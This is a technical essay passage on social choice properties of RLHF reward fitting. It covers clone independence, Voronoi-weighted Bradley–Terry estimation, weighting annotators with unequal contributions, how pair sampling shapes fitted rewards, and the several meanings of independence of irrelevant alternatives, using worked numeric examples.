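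Instant runoff is independent of clones because an eliminated clone's votes transfer to another clone. But it violates Condorcet consistency and monotonicity, so Tideman proposed ranked pairs, which satisfies both. He showed that ranked pairs is independent of clones except possibly when some votes are tied or some margins are equal. Zavist and Tideman (1989) removed these exceptions with a special tie-breaking rule in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*.

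A rule can follow majorities and still fail independence of clones. In the earlier election with 23 voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so Copeland's rule ties all three. Adding a copy of B gives A a second win while C still has only one, so C drops out of the tie. Kemeny's rule puts B first by overruling A's one-vote margin over B. With three extra copies of A, it would have to overrule that margin four times, so it overrules B's three-vote margin over C instead and puts C first. Ranked pairs still puts B first. Losses that lead to Copeland's or Kemeny's rule can therefore also change their result when the model produces near-duplicate responses.

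In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) study a stricter axiom that also covers the choice among clones. A rule that satisfies it picks the best version of the best answer, whether it compares all versions at once or first chooses an answer and then a version of it. Most of the common clone-independent rules they examined violate this axiom, but a variant of ranked pairs satisfies it.

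Near-duplicate responses are hard to avoid with language models. Each InstructGPT contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, so if the model had only three substantive answers, at least one had to appear more than once. Halpern and colleagues warn that the effect of near-duplicates on rewards can grow as models write more fluent paraphrases, but they do not measure how common near-duplicates are.

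### One near-copy changes the winner

Suppose the model in the running example also generates a′, a slightly clumsier version of a, and all five annotators rank it just below a. Three ballots become a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ c, and two become b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ a′.

Before the copy a′ was added, the Borda points were 7 for b, 6 for a and 2 for c. They are now 11 for a, 9 for b, 6 for a′ and 4 for c, so a wins instead of b. Response a gains one point from every annotator for beating its copy, while b gains only two points, one from each annotator who prefers it to both versions of a.

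Before the copy was added, the fitted reward of b was 0.305 above that of a. With the copy, a is 0.465 above b, although nobody has changed their mind about a, b or c. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplied the odds of b against a by 21 before the change, and now multiplies the odds of a against b by about 105. The copy's reward is 1.13 below that of a, although the two texts are almost the same, because the Bradley–Terry model fits a large reward gap to a unanimous vote.

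Exact copies have a weaker effect. Annotators who can't tell *a* from its copy choose between them at random, so each copy adds 0.5 to *a*'s Borda count and 0.4 to *b*'s. Since *b* starts 0.2 ahead, two copies produce a tie and three move *a* into first place.

| Copies of a | Votes between a and each copy | Borda count of a | Borda count of b | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2 | 1.4 | b |
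| One | All for a | 2.2 | 1.8 | a |
| One | Even | 1.7 | 1.8 | b |
| Two | Even | 2.2 | 2.2 | Tie |
| Three | Even | 2.7 | 2.6 | a and its copies |

A single copy of a is enough if more than 60% of annotators prefer a to the copy and the copy does as well as a against b and c.

### Exact and approximate clones

Tideman's definition needs complete ballots, which preference datasets rarely contain. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define clones by distance instead. Each response has a feature vector, such as a text embedding. Each annotator has a private reward function and chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry probability for their rewards. An annotator's rewards for two responses can differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the responses' vectors.

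Exact clones have the same vector, so every annotator values them equally. A developer can handle them by merging their data before training. But sampled responses are rarely identical, and merging near-copies requires a cutoff distance. A copy just beyond the cutoff would still count as a separate response, while two responses within it would get the same reward even if annotators clearly preferred one to the other.

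Procaccia and colleagues therefore define robustness to approximate clones as a kind of continuity. For every finite set M of responses and every δ > 0, there must be an ε > 0 with the following property. Add a response x′ within distance ε of some x in M, and let r and r′ be the rewards fitted before and after. Then

|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r(y) − r′(y)| ≤ δ for every y in M.

Both datasets must be representative, meaning that their recorded vote shares equal the population's. Otherwise, a copy could bring useful new data. The definition is stricter than Tideman's because it requires all the rewards to stay nearly the same, not only the winner. But ε may depend on M, so there is no fixed distance at which copies become harmless.

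Standard Bradley–Terry fitting with a penalty on squared rewards fails this test even for an exact copy. The proof uses three groups of annotators, who all assign rewards of ln 100, ln 10 and 0 to their first, second and third choices. Of the annotators, 40% rank the responses a, b, c; 30% rank them c, a, b; and 30% rank them b, c, a. Overall, annotators choose a over b 64% of the time, b over c 64% of the time and c over a 55% of the time.

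If each response also gets half a point against itself, as in the paper, the Borda counts are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes the counts to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each version of c. The fitted winner changes from a to b, so the reward of at least one of them must have changed. The copy is at distance zero from c, so no choice of ε can make that change smaller.

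### Weighting responses by the space around them

The remedy in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* gives less weight to responses with close neighbors. Let S be the space of all possible responses, with finite volume. The weight w(x) of a response x is the fraction of S's volume that lies closer to x than to any other response in the dataset. These regions form a Voronoi diagram, so the weights add up to one.

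In the paper's illustration, S is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the response (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025, while the copy gets 0.395. The weights of the other two responses fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

The weighted estimator minimizes

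−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where p(x ≻ y) is the recorded share of votes for x over y and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the slope for r(x) to zero and dividing by w(x) gives

Σ_y w(y) p(x ≻ y) = λ r(x) + Σ_y w(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the average share of votes that x wins, with each opponent counted according to its weight. As in the proof of the Borda result, the estimator ranks responses by this weighted average. Adding an exact copy of a response divides that response's weight between the two and changes nothing else. In the running example, b therefore stays ahead of a no matter how many exact copies of a the model generates.

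For approximate copies, the proof of robustness bounds how far the new weights and vote shares can move the minimum of the loss. The bound depends on how sharply the loss curves, which depends on the smallest weight. The proof has a gap because it uses the smallest weight from before the copy was added, and afterward either the original response or its copy may have almost no weight. In the square, the weight of (1, 1) shrinks to zero as the copy approaches it along the top edge.

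The theorem still holds, and the equation above gives a shorter proof. In the first fit, the copy is assigned the same reward as its original. The response whose reward rises most between the two fits keeps or increases its lead over every other response, so its predicted wins can fall only because the weights have changed. Its reward therefore rises by at most the combined effect of the changes in weights and vote shares, divided by λ. The same argument bounds the largest fall. Both the rise and the fall vanish as the copy approaches the original, although the bound is looser when the penalty is weaker.

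Like ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, the estimator has a unique minimum and satisfies Pareto optimality on complete rankings, for the same reason as the Borda count. It gives the same rewards as the ordinary estimator when all weights are equal and the penalties are on the same scale. It also keeps the ordinary estimator's main defect, since with equal weights it still ranks b above a, the Condorcet winner, in the original running example.

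It also doesn't undo the effect of a′, the clumsier version of a that all five annotators rank just below a. Suppose a, b and c start with a third of the weight each, and a and a′ split a's third equally once a′ is added. The weighted averages are 0.65 for a and 0.63 for b, so a still wins. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that votes between very similar responses are nearly even. People's votes between paraphrases may well be nearly even, but the votes of an AI judge that always picks the slightly longer version would not be.

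Here, response a comes first only if the copy gets more than 40% of the one-third weight that the two versions share. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to Voronoi weights for related reasons. The weights jump when a copy becomes exact, and close neighbors can get very different weights, such as 0.395 and 0.025 in the square. Their paper is about tests in a benchmark, but the same mathematics applies to responses.

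Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that no weighting can meet three natural requirements at once. A group of near-copies must keep the weight that a single response in its place would have, symmetric arrangements must get equal weights, and almost identical responses must get similar weights. With one isolated response and a tight group of three, the first two requirements give each member of the group 1/6 if the three form an equilateral triangle. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get about 1/8 each and the third gets about 1/4. This holds however small the group is, so almost identical responses can get very different weights, which violates the third requirement. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up the first requirement. Their weighting functions treat near-copies almost equally and let the weights of nearby responses shift when a copy is added.

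### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested their estimator on a single request, to describe Paris. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and had it play three types of annotator. The first type, 40% of the population, ranked romance first, art second and food third. The second, 30%, ranked food first, romance second and art third. The third, also 30%, ranked art first, food second and romance third.

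Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. For the first, they drew the focus of each description at random from the three topics. For the second, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food from about a third to about a half. They turned the texts into embeddings and reduced these to 1,500 dimensions. They then trained a small neural network on each dataset and averaged the results over 20 runs.

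With ordinary fitting, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With weighted fitting, the averages for the three topics hardly changed between the datasets.

The Borda count predicts the reversal under ordinary fitting. If the simulated annotators had always followed their stated tastes and chosen at random within a topic, romance would have won 53% of its comparisons in the first dataset, art 50% and food 47%. In the second, art would have won 55%, romance 50% and food about 48%. Art gains most because it does best against food.

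The experiment confirms that a mechanism known from theory also appears with text and a neural network. Procaccia and colleagues point out that it does not estimate how often this happens, because they chose the topics and the population to produce the effect. The added responses were new descriptions on a similar topic rather than near-copies of particular texts. Each response appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one candidate.

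The weights are harder to interpret. Procaccia and colleagues took S to be the unit cube and estimated each weight from 100,000 random points. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, while a typical random point in a cube with 1,500 dimensions is about 22 from the origin. All the responses are therefore far from nearly every random point, and which one is nearest may depend little on how many neighbors it has. A second run used a space closer to the observed embeddings, and romance again came first in both datasets.

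### Which distance to use

The guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding, distance and space S. Halpern and colleagues say the method replaces finding duplicates with specifying when responses are close.

This choice can decide the winner even when no responses are copies. In the running example with three responses, the weighted estimator ranks b first only if c has more than a fifth of the total weight. If a developer chose a space with little room around c, the same votes would rank a first.

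Small edits that reverse the meaning are especially difficult to handle, because an embedding may place "The drug is safe during pregnancy" close to "The drug is not safe during pregnancy". If b and c were such a pair, they might share half the weight while a had the other half. Then a would overtake b if c got less than 40% of the shared half. The unanimous votes for b over c, which may be the most informative in the dataset, would count for less because the embedding places the correct answer and its negation close together. Weighting is still safer than merging here because it keeps separate rewards for b and c and ranks b higher, whereas merging would make their rewards equal.

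The opposite error is also possible, since two paraphrases can be far apart in an embedding. A reward model may then score them differently no matter how developers weight the data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving edits can flip a reward model's preference between two responses. The robustness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to rewards that training can set separately.

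Some rules don't need to measure the distance between responses. One is the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect it. Approximate copies can still change it, however close they are, though the effect may be modest in practice. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added up to 1,000 nearly redundant prompts to a comparison of language models. A game-theoretic rating designed to ignore exact copies changed gradually, while Elo ratings, which use a logistic model like Bradley–Terry's, became increasingly skewed. The experiment duplicated prompts rather than responses, so it is only indirect evidence about reward learning.

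### Whether repetition is evidence

Reducing the weight of a cluster is right only if its size contains no information that the fit should use. Size might be informative, since a model that gives the same answer eight times out of ten is probably confident in it, and frequent answers to factual questions may be more likely to be correct. Ordinary fitting doesn't use frequency this way, because copies enter the Borda count as opponents, not as additional votes for the answer they repeat. In the proof with three groups of annotators, copying c helps b most, because b has the best record against c, and c remains last.

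A better argument for counting every copy is that a response's average share of wins against samples from the reference policy measures how often annotators would prefer it to what the model would otherwise have written. Identity preference optimization rewards this quantity. If developers also want to improve it, answers that the model gives more often should carry more weight, and Voronoi weights discard relevant information. They replace the model's distribution with a uniform one over an embedding space, much of which may not correspond to any text.

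The argument works only if the dataset is a fair sample of what the reference policy produces. Developers who filter responses, combine the outputs of several models or reuse an old dataset don't have such a sample, so the number of copies depends on how they assembled the data.

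## Annotators who supply unequal numbers of comparisons

The standard loss is a sum over comparisons, so an annotator who submits a hundred has a hundred times the weight of someone who submits one. A prolific annotator therefore changes the fit by adding votes, whereas copies of a response change it by adding more responses to compare the others with.

### Anonymity and equal weight

The standard loss is anonymous, because swapping the annotators' names doesn't change it. Equal weight is a separate requirement that each annotator have the same total influence, however many comparisons they supply. One way to test for equal weight is to duplicate all of one annotator's comparisons and see whether the output changes, which it usually does under the standard loss.

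The two requirements are easy to confuse because they coincide in an ordinary election, where each voter casts one ballot. They also coincide in Ge and colleagues' model, where each annotator submits one ranking of all the candidates and so counts once for every pair.

Giving each comparison equal weight and giving each annotator equal weight can produce opposite rankings when annotators can submit as many comparisons as they like. Suppose a reward model gives matching responses to similar prompts the same reward. One annotator judges eight such prompts and prefers a to b every time, while two others judge one prompt each and prefer b. The loss then contains eight votes for a and two for b. With only two responses, the fitted reward gap is ln(8/2), or about 1.39 in favor of a. If each annotator's comparisons are instead weighted to sum to one, a has a total weight of 1 and b has 2, so the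 gap is ln(1/2), or about −0.69, which puts b first. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a against b by about a million in the first case, and its odds of b against a by about a thousand in the second.

Both methods are anonymous, since the weights depend only on how many comparisons each annotator submitted. But two of the three annotators prefer b, so only the weighted fit satisfies majority consistency here. With two responses and equal contributions, Bradley–Terry always follows the majority, so the other method fails here only because the counts are unequal.

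Unequal contributions can also change the winner in the running example, where Bradley–Terry puts b first if everyone contributes equally. If the three annotators who rank a first each supply more than a third more comparisons than each of the other two, spread evenly over the pairs, a overtakes b. Pareto optimality still holds under this kind of inequality, because every annotator has some weight on every pair and all of them prefer b to c.

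### How unequal contributions are

The clearest figures come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. The most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of these votes, or dozens each, while the rest averaged two or three. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person may have several and an office may share one.

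Less information is published about datasets collected for training. The table combines figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, with figures on MultiPref from *Whose Gold?* (2026) and *ResponseRank* (2025).

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average judgments per annotator | Annotators per prompt |
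|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 184 | 4 |

In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249, almost ten times as many. Paid annotators with assigned tasks probably contribute more evenly than volunteers on a website, but this difference is still large.

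Anthropic's public data have no annotator identifiers, and *Whose Gold?* reports that HelpSteer2, which contains only averaged scores, has none either. Without identifiers, nobody outside the companies that collected the data can measure or correct for differences in how many comparisons each annotator supplied.

Unequal contributions distort a result only if prolific annotators judge differently from the rest. Chen and colleagues found that the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models, and by 1.65 when the most active 1% of voters were excluded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged one of its measures both over pairs and over annotators, and the results differed by less than a point in each category. These checks are reassuring about the two statistics, but they don't test whether a fitted reward would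 rank responses differently.

### Dividing by each person's count

The most direct remedy divides each comparison's loss by the number of comparisons its annotator supplied. For n annotators, of whom annotator i supplied Nᵢ comparisons, the loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢⱼ is the ordinary loss on annotator i's j-th comparison. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, describe this as "one person, one voice". It is equivalent to choosing an annotator at random and then choosing one of her comparisons at random. Theoretical models often assume something similar. Procaccia and colleagues, for instance, draw a new annotator at random for each comparison, which makes contributions equal on average without any weights.

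This weighting increases variance, because the influence of a person who submitted one comparison depends entirely on one click. Suppose one of the two annotators who prefer b clicked on a by mistake. The ordinary gap rises from 1.39 to 2.20 and the winner stays the same, but the weighted gap rises from −0.69 to 0.69 and the winner changes. A common measure of the loss of precision, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, shows that the ten weighted comparisons are about as precise as 4.2 equally weighted ones.

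The way the weights are implemented can also undo part of the correction. Sana and colleagues divide the weighted loss in each training batch by the batch's total weight, which keeps the size of the updates stable. But if a batch held only one comparison, its weight would cancel, and every comparison would count equally again. Their batches held about 33 comparisons, judging by the number of updates, so the distortion should be much smaller, but not zero.

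Weighting people equally also weights pairs unequally when annotators see different pairs. Suppose one annotator makes all ten comparisons of a with b, while ten other people each make one comparison of b with c. Both pairs have ten comparisons, but the first pair gets a total weight of 1 and the second gets 10. This difference alone can change the ranking, because the Borda result requires equal weight on every pair.

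Weighting also cannot make up for opinions that nobody recorded. In PRISM only one person judges each prompt, so the weights have an effect only because the reward model shares parameters across prompts. Which people's judgments are weighed against each other then depends on which prompts the model represents as similar.

### Merging datasets

If several datasets compare only a with b and each favors a, counting comparisons also favors a in the pooled data, but weighting annotators equally can favor b. Suppose two regular annotators each compare a with b once a week and always prefer a, while a different newcomer makes one comparison each week and prefers b. Each week's data favor a by two to one under either method. After three weeks, the pooled data contain six votes for a and three for b, so the ordinary fit still favors a. But those votes come from two people who prefer a and three who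 prefer b, so the weighted fit favors b, with a gap of ln(2/3), or −0.41.

The reversal can occur only when some people appear in more than one dataset. Dai and Fleisig describe the classical form of consistency as a condition on separate groups of voters that each select the same winner. Equal weighting doesn't violate that condition on a single pair, because each person's vote enters only one group's total. The weekly result also looks less like a defect if the weights are meant to count people, since regular annotators should not be counted again each week. Developers still have to keep identifiers consistent across datasets and recompute the weights whenever they add data.

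### Capping contributions

A cap limits each annotator's total weight to K and doesn't change the weight of anyone below it. Developers can apply a cap by discarding comparisons at random or, to waste less data, by giving each of an annotator's comparisons the weight K/Nᵢ when Nᵢ exceeds K. The table shows several weightings applied to the example with eight votes against two. In the last row, the annotator who prefers a is assumed to represent 60% of the population, and the other two together represent the remaining 40%.

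| Weighting | Weight for a | Weight for b | Reward gap of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison counts once | 8 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Cap of four | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Cap of two | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each person counts once | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |
| Population shares | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

A cap reduces the variance compared with full equality, since one annotator's single comparison no longer weighs as much as another's eight. But the winner now depends on the value of the cap, which neither anonymity nor any majority axiom determines. Merging datasets is also still a problem with a cap, because a regular annotator may stay below it in every weekly dataset and exceed it in the pool.

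### One reward per annotator

Developers can instead fit a separate reward function to each annotator's comparisons, use it to rank all the responses, and apply a voting rule to these rankings. Each annotator then casts one complete ballot. In principle, this solves the problem of annotators comparing different pairs, because each fitted reward function also ranks responses the annotator never saw. Developers can use any voting rule, including those that satisfy the majority axioms.

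Most annotators supply too little data. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, which can't determine a linear reward on an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Much of each ballot would then come from the penalty or prior that the developers chose rather than from the annotator. Careless data selection makes this worse. *ResponseRank* notes that sampling comparisons uniformly from a dataset can leave some annotators with only one, so its experiments add annotators' comparisons in whole groups until the dataset reaches the desired size.

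Averaging the fitted rewards instead of the rankings can make the result depend again on how many comparisons each annotator supplies. In the example, each annotator is perfectly consistent, so only a penalty keeps her rewards finite, and the penalty shrinks the gap between them less with eight comparisons than with one. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards, the first annotator's gap is 3.73 in favor of a, and each of the others has a gap of 2.13 in favor of b. The average favors b by 0.17. With a penalty ten times as strong, the gaps are 1.97 and 0.67, and the average favors a by 0.21. Under either penalty, two of the three rankings place b above a.

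### Weighting to match a population

Weighting annotators equally represents them fairly, but they may not resemble the people the model will serve. Sana and colleagues address this with sortition, the random selection used for citizens' assemblies. They set quotas for US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. An algorithm then constructs a lottery over panels of 145 people that meet the quotas, making the lowest selection probability of any annotator as high as possible. Hard Panel trains only on the comparisons of a single panel drawn from the lottery. Soft Panel trains on everyone's comparisons, weighting each one by the annotator's probability of selection divided by the number of comparisons she supplied. The Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over the panels the lottery could draw.

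This weighting deliberately violates anonymity, since the fit can change if two annotators with different selection probabilities swap their comparisons. People with the same quota attributes have equal probabilities, so anonymity still holds within each demographic group. Variance rises again if a few members of a scarce group must represent many people. Sana and colleagues mention clipping the weights to control it, which makes the weighted sample match the population less closely.

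In one experiment, versions of Llama 3.1 8B were trained with DPO on PRISM, and GPT-5.2 ranked their answers to 3,000 questions by how well the answers followed principles that a representative sample of Americans had written and voted on. Soft Panel beat ordinary training on all the data 52.0% of the time, and Hard Panel beat it 61.8% of the time.

The gap between these figures is a reason for caution. If representativeness caused Hard Panel's advantage, Soft Panel should share most of it, since it optimizes the average of the same objective. But every model received the same number of updates, so Hard Panel went through its 5,737 pairs about 20 times, while the models trained on all 57,750 pairs went through theirs twice. The starting model had no instruction tuning, so it may have learned to answer better just from the repetition. Sana and colleagues retrained with fewer updates and found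 the same order with slightly smaller gaps, but Hard Panel still made about 13 passes through its pairs. They drew only one panel, and only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US sample.

The cleaner comparison is between Soft Panel and ordinary training, because both used the same pairs the same number of times. Soft Panel gained two percentage points over ordinary training, but it also introduced the population weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from counting people equally.

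### When counting comparisons is right

If annotators are noisy observers of one truth and their errors are independent, every comparison carries the same information, and maximum likelihood correctly counts each one once. Suppose each comparison is right 84% of the time. Eight votes to two for a over b then make a about 21,000 times as likely as b to be the better one. Dividing each vote by the number of comparisons its annotator supplied would reverse this nearly certain conclusion.

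*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which determine whether this argument applies. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Weighting by number of comparisons suits evidence about facts, such as whether an answer is true. It suits authority poorly because, on Coyne's account, annotators have authority only as a random or representative group, and answering more questions doesn't make anyone more representative. Evidence about what a community finds offensive resembles a poll, which counts people rather than comparisons. Coyne recommends separating such dimensions and designing a different procedure for each, so one dataset could weight some dimensions by comparisons and others by people.

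Even for facts, eight answers from one person are rarely independent. If she misunderstands the question, she may get all eight wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average probability that a person chooses a. If the number of comparisons people supply is unrelated to their opinions, the most precise weights are proportional to

N/(N + k),

where N is a person's number of comparisons and k is the variance of her answers around her own average, divided by the variance between people's averages. If everyone has the same average, k is infinite and the weights are proportional to N. If each person always gives the same answer but people differ, k is zero and everyone counts equally. In between, the weight rises with N and levels off, like a cap without a sharp edge.

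Real disagreement among annotators quickly moves the formula's weights toward equality. If 60% of people prefer a and each reports her preference correctly 84% of the time, k is about 1.2. An annotator with eight comparisons then has a weight of 0.87 and an annotator with one has 0.45, so a has 49% of the total weight in the example. The formula is unreliable if people who prefer a also annotate more, because their extra comparisons bias the estimate and any weight that grows with N keeps some of that bias.

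## Which pairs are compared, and independence of irrelevant alternatives

If people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, and the ranking of the responses can depend on it too. Whoever selects the pairs therefore influences the result, even with honest, fairly weighted annotators and unlimited data.

### The first-order condition with sampling weights

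Let ρ_ij be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, and let p_ij be the share of those in which annotators prefer i. With separate rewards, the first-order condition for Bradley–Terry becomes

Σ_j ρ_ij p_ij = Σ_j ρ_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

Each response's predicted wins still equal its observed wins, but pairs that are compared more often get more weight. In the running example, a overtakes b if annotators compare a with b more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

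Developers often draw both responses independently from one distribution μ, which makes ρ_ij proportional to μ_i μ_j. The factor μ_i then cancels:

Σ_j μ_j p_ij = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j).

The rewards rank responses by the left side, as in the proof of the Borda result. Halpern and colleagues describe the left side as a Borda score against an opponent drawn at random from the distribution that generated the candidates. In the running example, a ranks above b exactly when c makes up less than a fifth of the samples, which is the same threshold as for identity preference optimization (IPO).

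Independent sampling protects unanimous preferences, because a response that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every other response. Other ways of choosing pairs don't guarantee this. Suppose five annotators rank d ≻ e ≻ g ≻ f, four rank g ≻ f ≻ d ≻ e and one ranks d ≻ f ≻ g ≻ e. All ten prefer d to e. If they compare only d with f, f with g, and g with e, the votes are 60% for d over f, 10% for f over g and 50% for g over e. The reward gaps are 0.41, −2.20 and 0, which puts d 1.79 below e and violates Pareto optimality, even though every response has its own reward. Adding direct comparisons of d with e corrects the order only when they are at least about 22% as frequent as comparisons of each of the other three pairs.

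In their work on how sampling shapes alignment, Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every μ if and only if the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. If they do, the true rewards match the vote on every pair, so the weights don't matter. For the converse, suppose μ puts nearly all its weight on two responses. The fitted reward gap between them must then approach the log odds of their vote. So if the rewards are the same for every μ, they must match the vote on every pair, which means the preferences fit Bradley–Terry. If the preferences don't fit, more data can't remove the effect of sampling.

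The order of the responses is more stable than their rewards. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, the majority for i over k is at least as large as the majorities for i over j and for j over k. They prove that IPO preserves the majority order of such preferences under every μ. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the same weighted average, so it also preserves the order. The running example isn't strongly transitive, because only 60% of annotators prefer a to c while all of them prefer b to c. For any number of responses above two, Chen and colleagues also construct majorities that form a ranking but aren't strongly transitive, for which a suitable μ can put the best response in any place except last.

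### A cycle with one pair left out

In the earlier cycle, two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c and two thirds prefer c to a. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the three responses get the same reward. If they never compare c with a, the reward for a exceeds the reward for b by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the reward for b exceeds the reward for c by the same amount. These gaps reproduce the two remaining majorities exactly.

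| Pair left out | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| c and a | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| a and b | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | b ≻ c ≻ a |
| b and c | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | c ≻ a ≻ b |

In each of the last three rows, the model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer the first response to the last, although two thirds prefer the last. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first against the last by about a million. The order can also be wrong when annotators do compare the pair, but less often than the other pairs. If they compare a and c half as often as they compare the other pairs, the order is still a ≻ b ≻ c, and the odds of a against c rise by a factor of about 29. If they compare a and c more often than the other pairs, the order reverses.

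*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example in which four responses are split into two groups and the pairs to compare are drawn from the model before preference training. One group does better on a statistic computed from annotators' true preferences in pairs with one response from each group, but its average reward under the fitted Bradley–Terry model is lower than the other group's.

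### Three conditions with the same name

Researchers use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) for at least three conditions, and Bradley–Terry has a different relation to each.

Arrow's condition, introduced at the start, requires that for a fixed set of responses, the collective order of a and b depend only on how annotators order those two. In the running example, Bradley–Terry puts b 0.305 above a. If the two annotators with b ≻ c ≻ a move c to last place, a leads b by 0.41, although no annotator has changed how they order a and b. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The theorem explains why no rule on rankings can have every property one might want.

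A different condition requires the winner to stay the same when developers remove a losing response. Bradley–Terry also fails this condition, because removing c from the running example moves a ahead of b. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same profile, with colors as the responses. It formally defines Arrow's condition but illustrates it by adding the third color. The two conditions give the same result here because moving c to the bottom of every ballot affects a and b exactly as removing it does. Results can differ for other rules. For example, a rule that followed one annotator's ranking when there were three responses and another's when there were two would satisfy Arrow's condition for each set, but removing a losing response could change its winner.

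Majority rules handle removal better when there is a Condorcet winner, since that response stays unbeaten when another is removed. In the cycle, however, any rule that follows the majority between two responses must change its winner when some losing response is removed. If a wins, removing b leaves a against c, and the majority prefers c. The same argument applies if b or c wins.

Under Luce's condition, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and choosing b doesn't depend on what other options are available. The condition describes how people choose rather than how a rule should combine their choices. The Bradley–Terry model includes this assumption about the people whose choices it models. For pairs, the condition implies that the odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. In the cycle, the odds of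 a against b and of b against c are both 2, so the odds of a against c should be 4, but they are 1/2.

A population can violate Luce's condition even if each member satisfies it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) assumes that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, but averages of such choices generally don't follow a Bradley–Terry model.

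If the population's preferences did satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption, the fitted gap between a and b would equal the log odds of the vote between them. Their order would then depend only on that vote, so removing other responses or changing the sampling weights wouldn't affect it. Bradley–Terry therefore violates Arrow's independence condition only when the preferences don't satisfy the model's assumption.

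### Choosing from more than two responses

With more than two responses per query, the usual loss extends Bradley–Terry by setting the probability of choosing y to exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r(y′)) over all the responses shown. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that this loss can make a model favor responses that most people reject.

The "dichotomy model" has two categories of response and two types of people. Each type prefers one category and chooses at random among the responses in it. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first category, and a query shows two responses from it and one from the second. The majority splits its choices, so the first two responses get 30% each and the third gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these shares gives the third response a reward ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than the others. If each query instead contained one response from each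 category, the majority's response would have the higher reward, by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version for queries with n ≥ 3 responses drawn from the base policy. Let ζ be the probability that this policy produces a response in the first category. The method fails if the share of people who prefer that category is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

F(ζ) is the average proportion of first-category responses in queries that contain both categories. For pairs it is always one half, so the category that most people prefer can't lose. For n = 3 it is (1 + ζ)/3, and as n grows it approaches ζ. If the base policy produces the popular category 80% of the time, F = 0.66 for queries with four responses, and a category that 65% of people prefer loses. Improving the base policy so that it produces the popular category more often therefore makes that category more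 likely to lose.

According to the theorem, the probability of producing the popular category falls to zero as the data grow, for both two-stage RLHF and DPO. This extreme result depends on a penalty that becomes negligible relative to the data. With a fixed β of 0.1, the gap of 0.29 would multiply the odds of the unpopular response by about 18.

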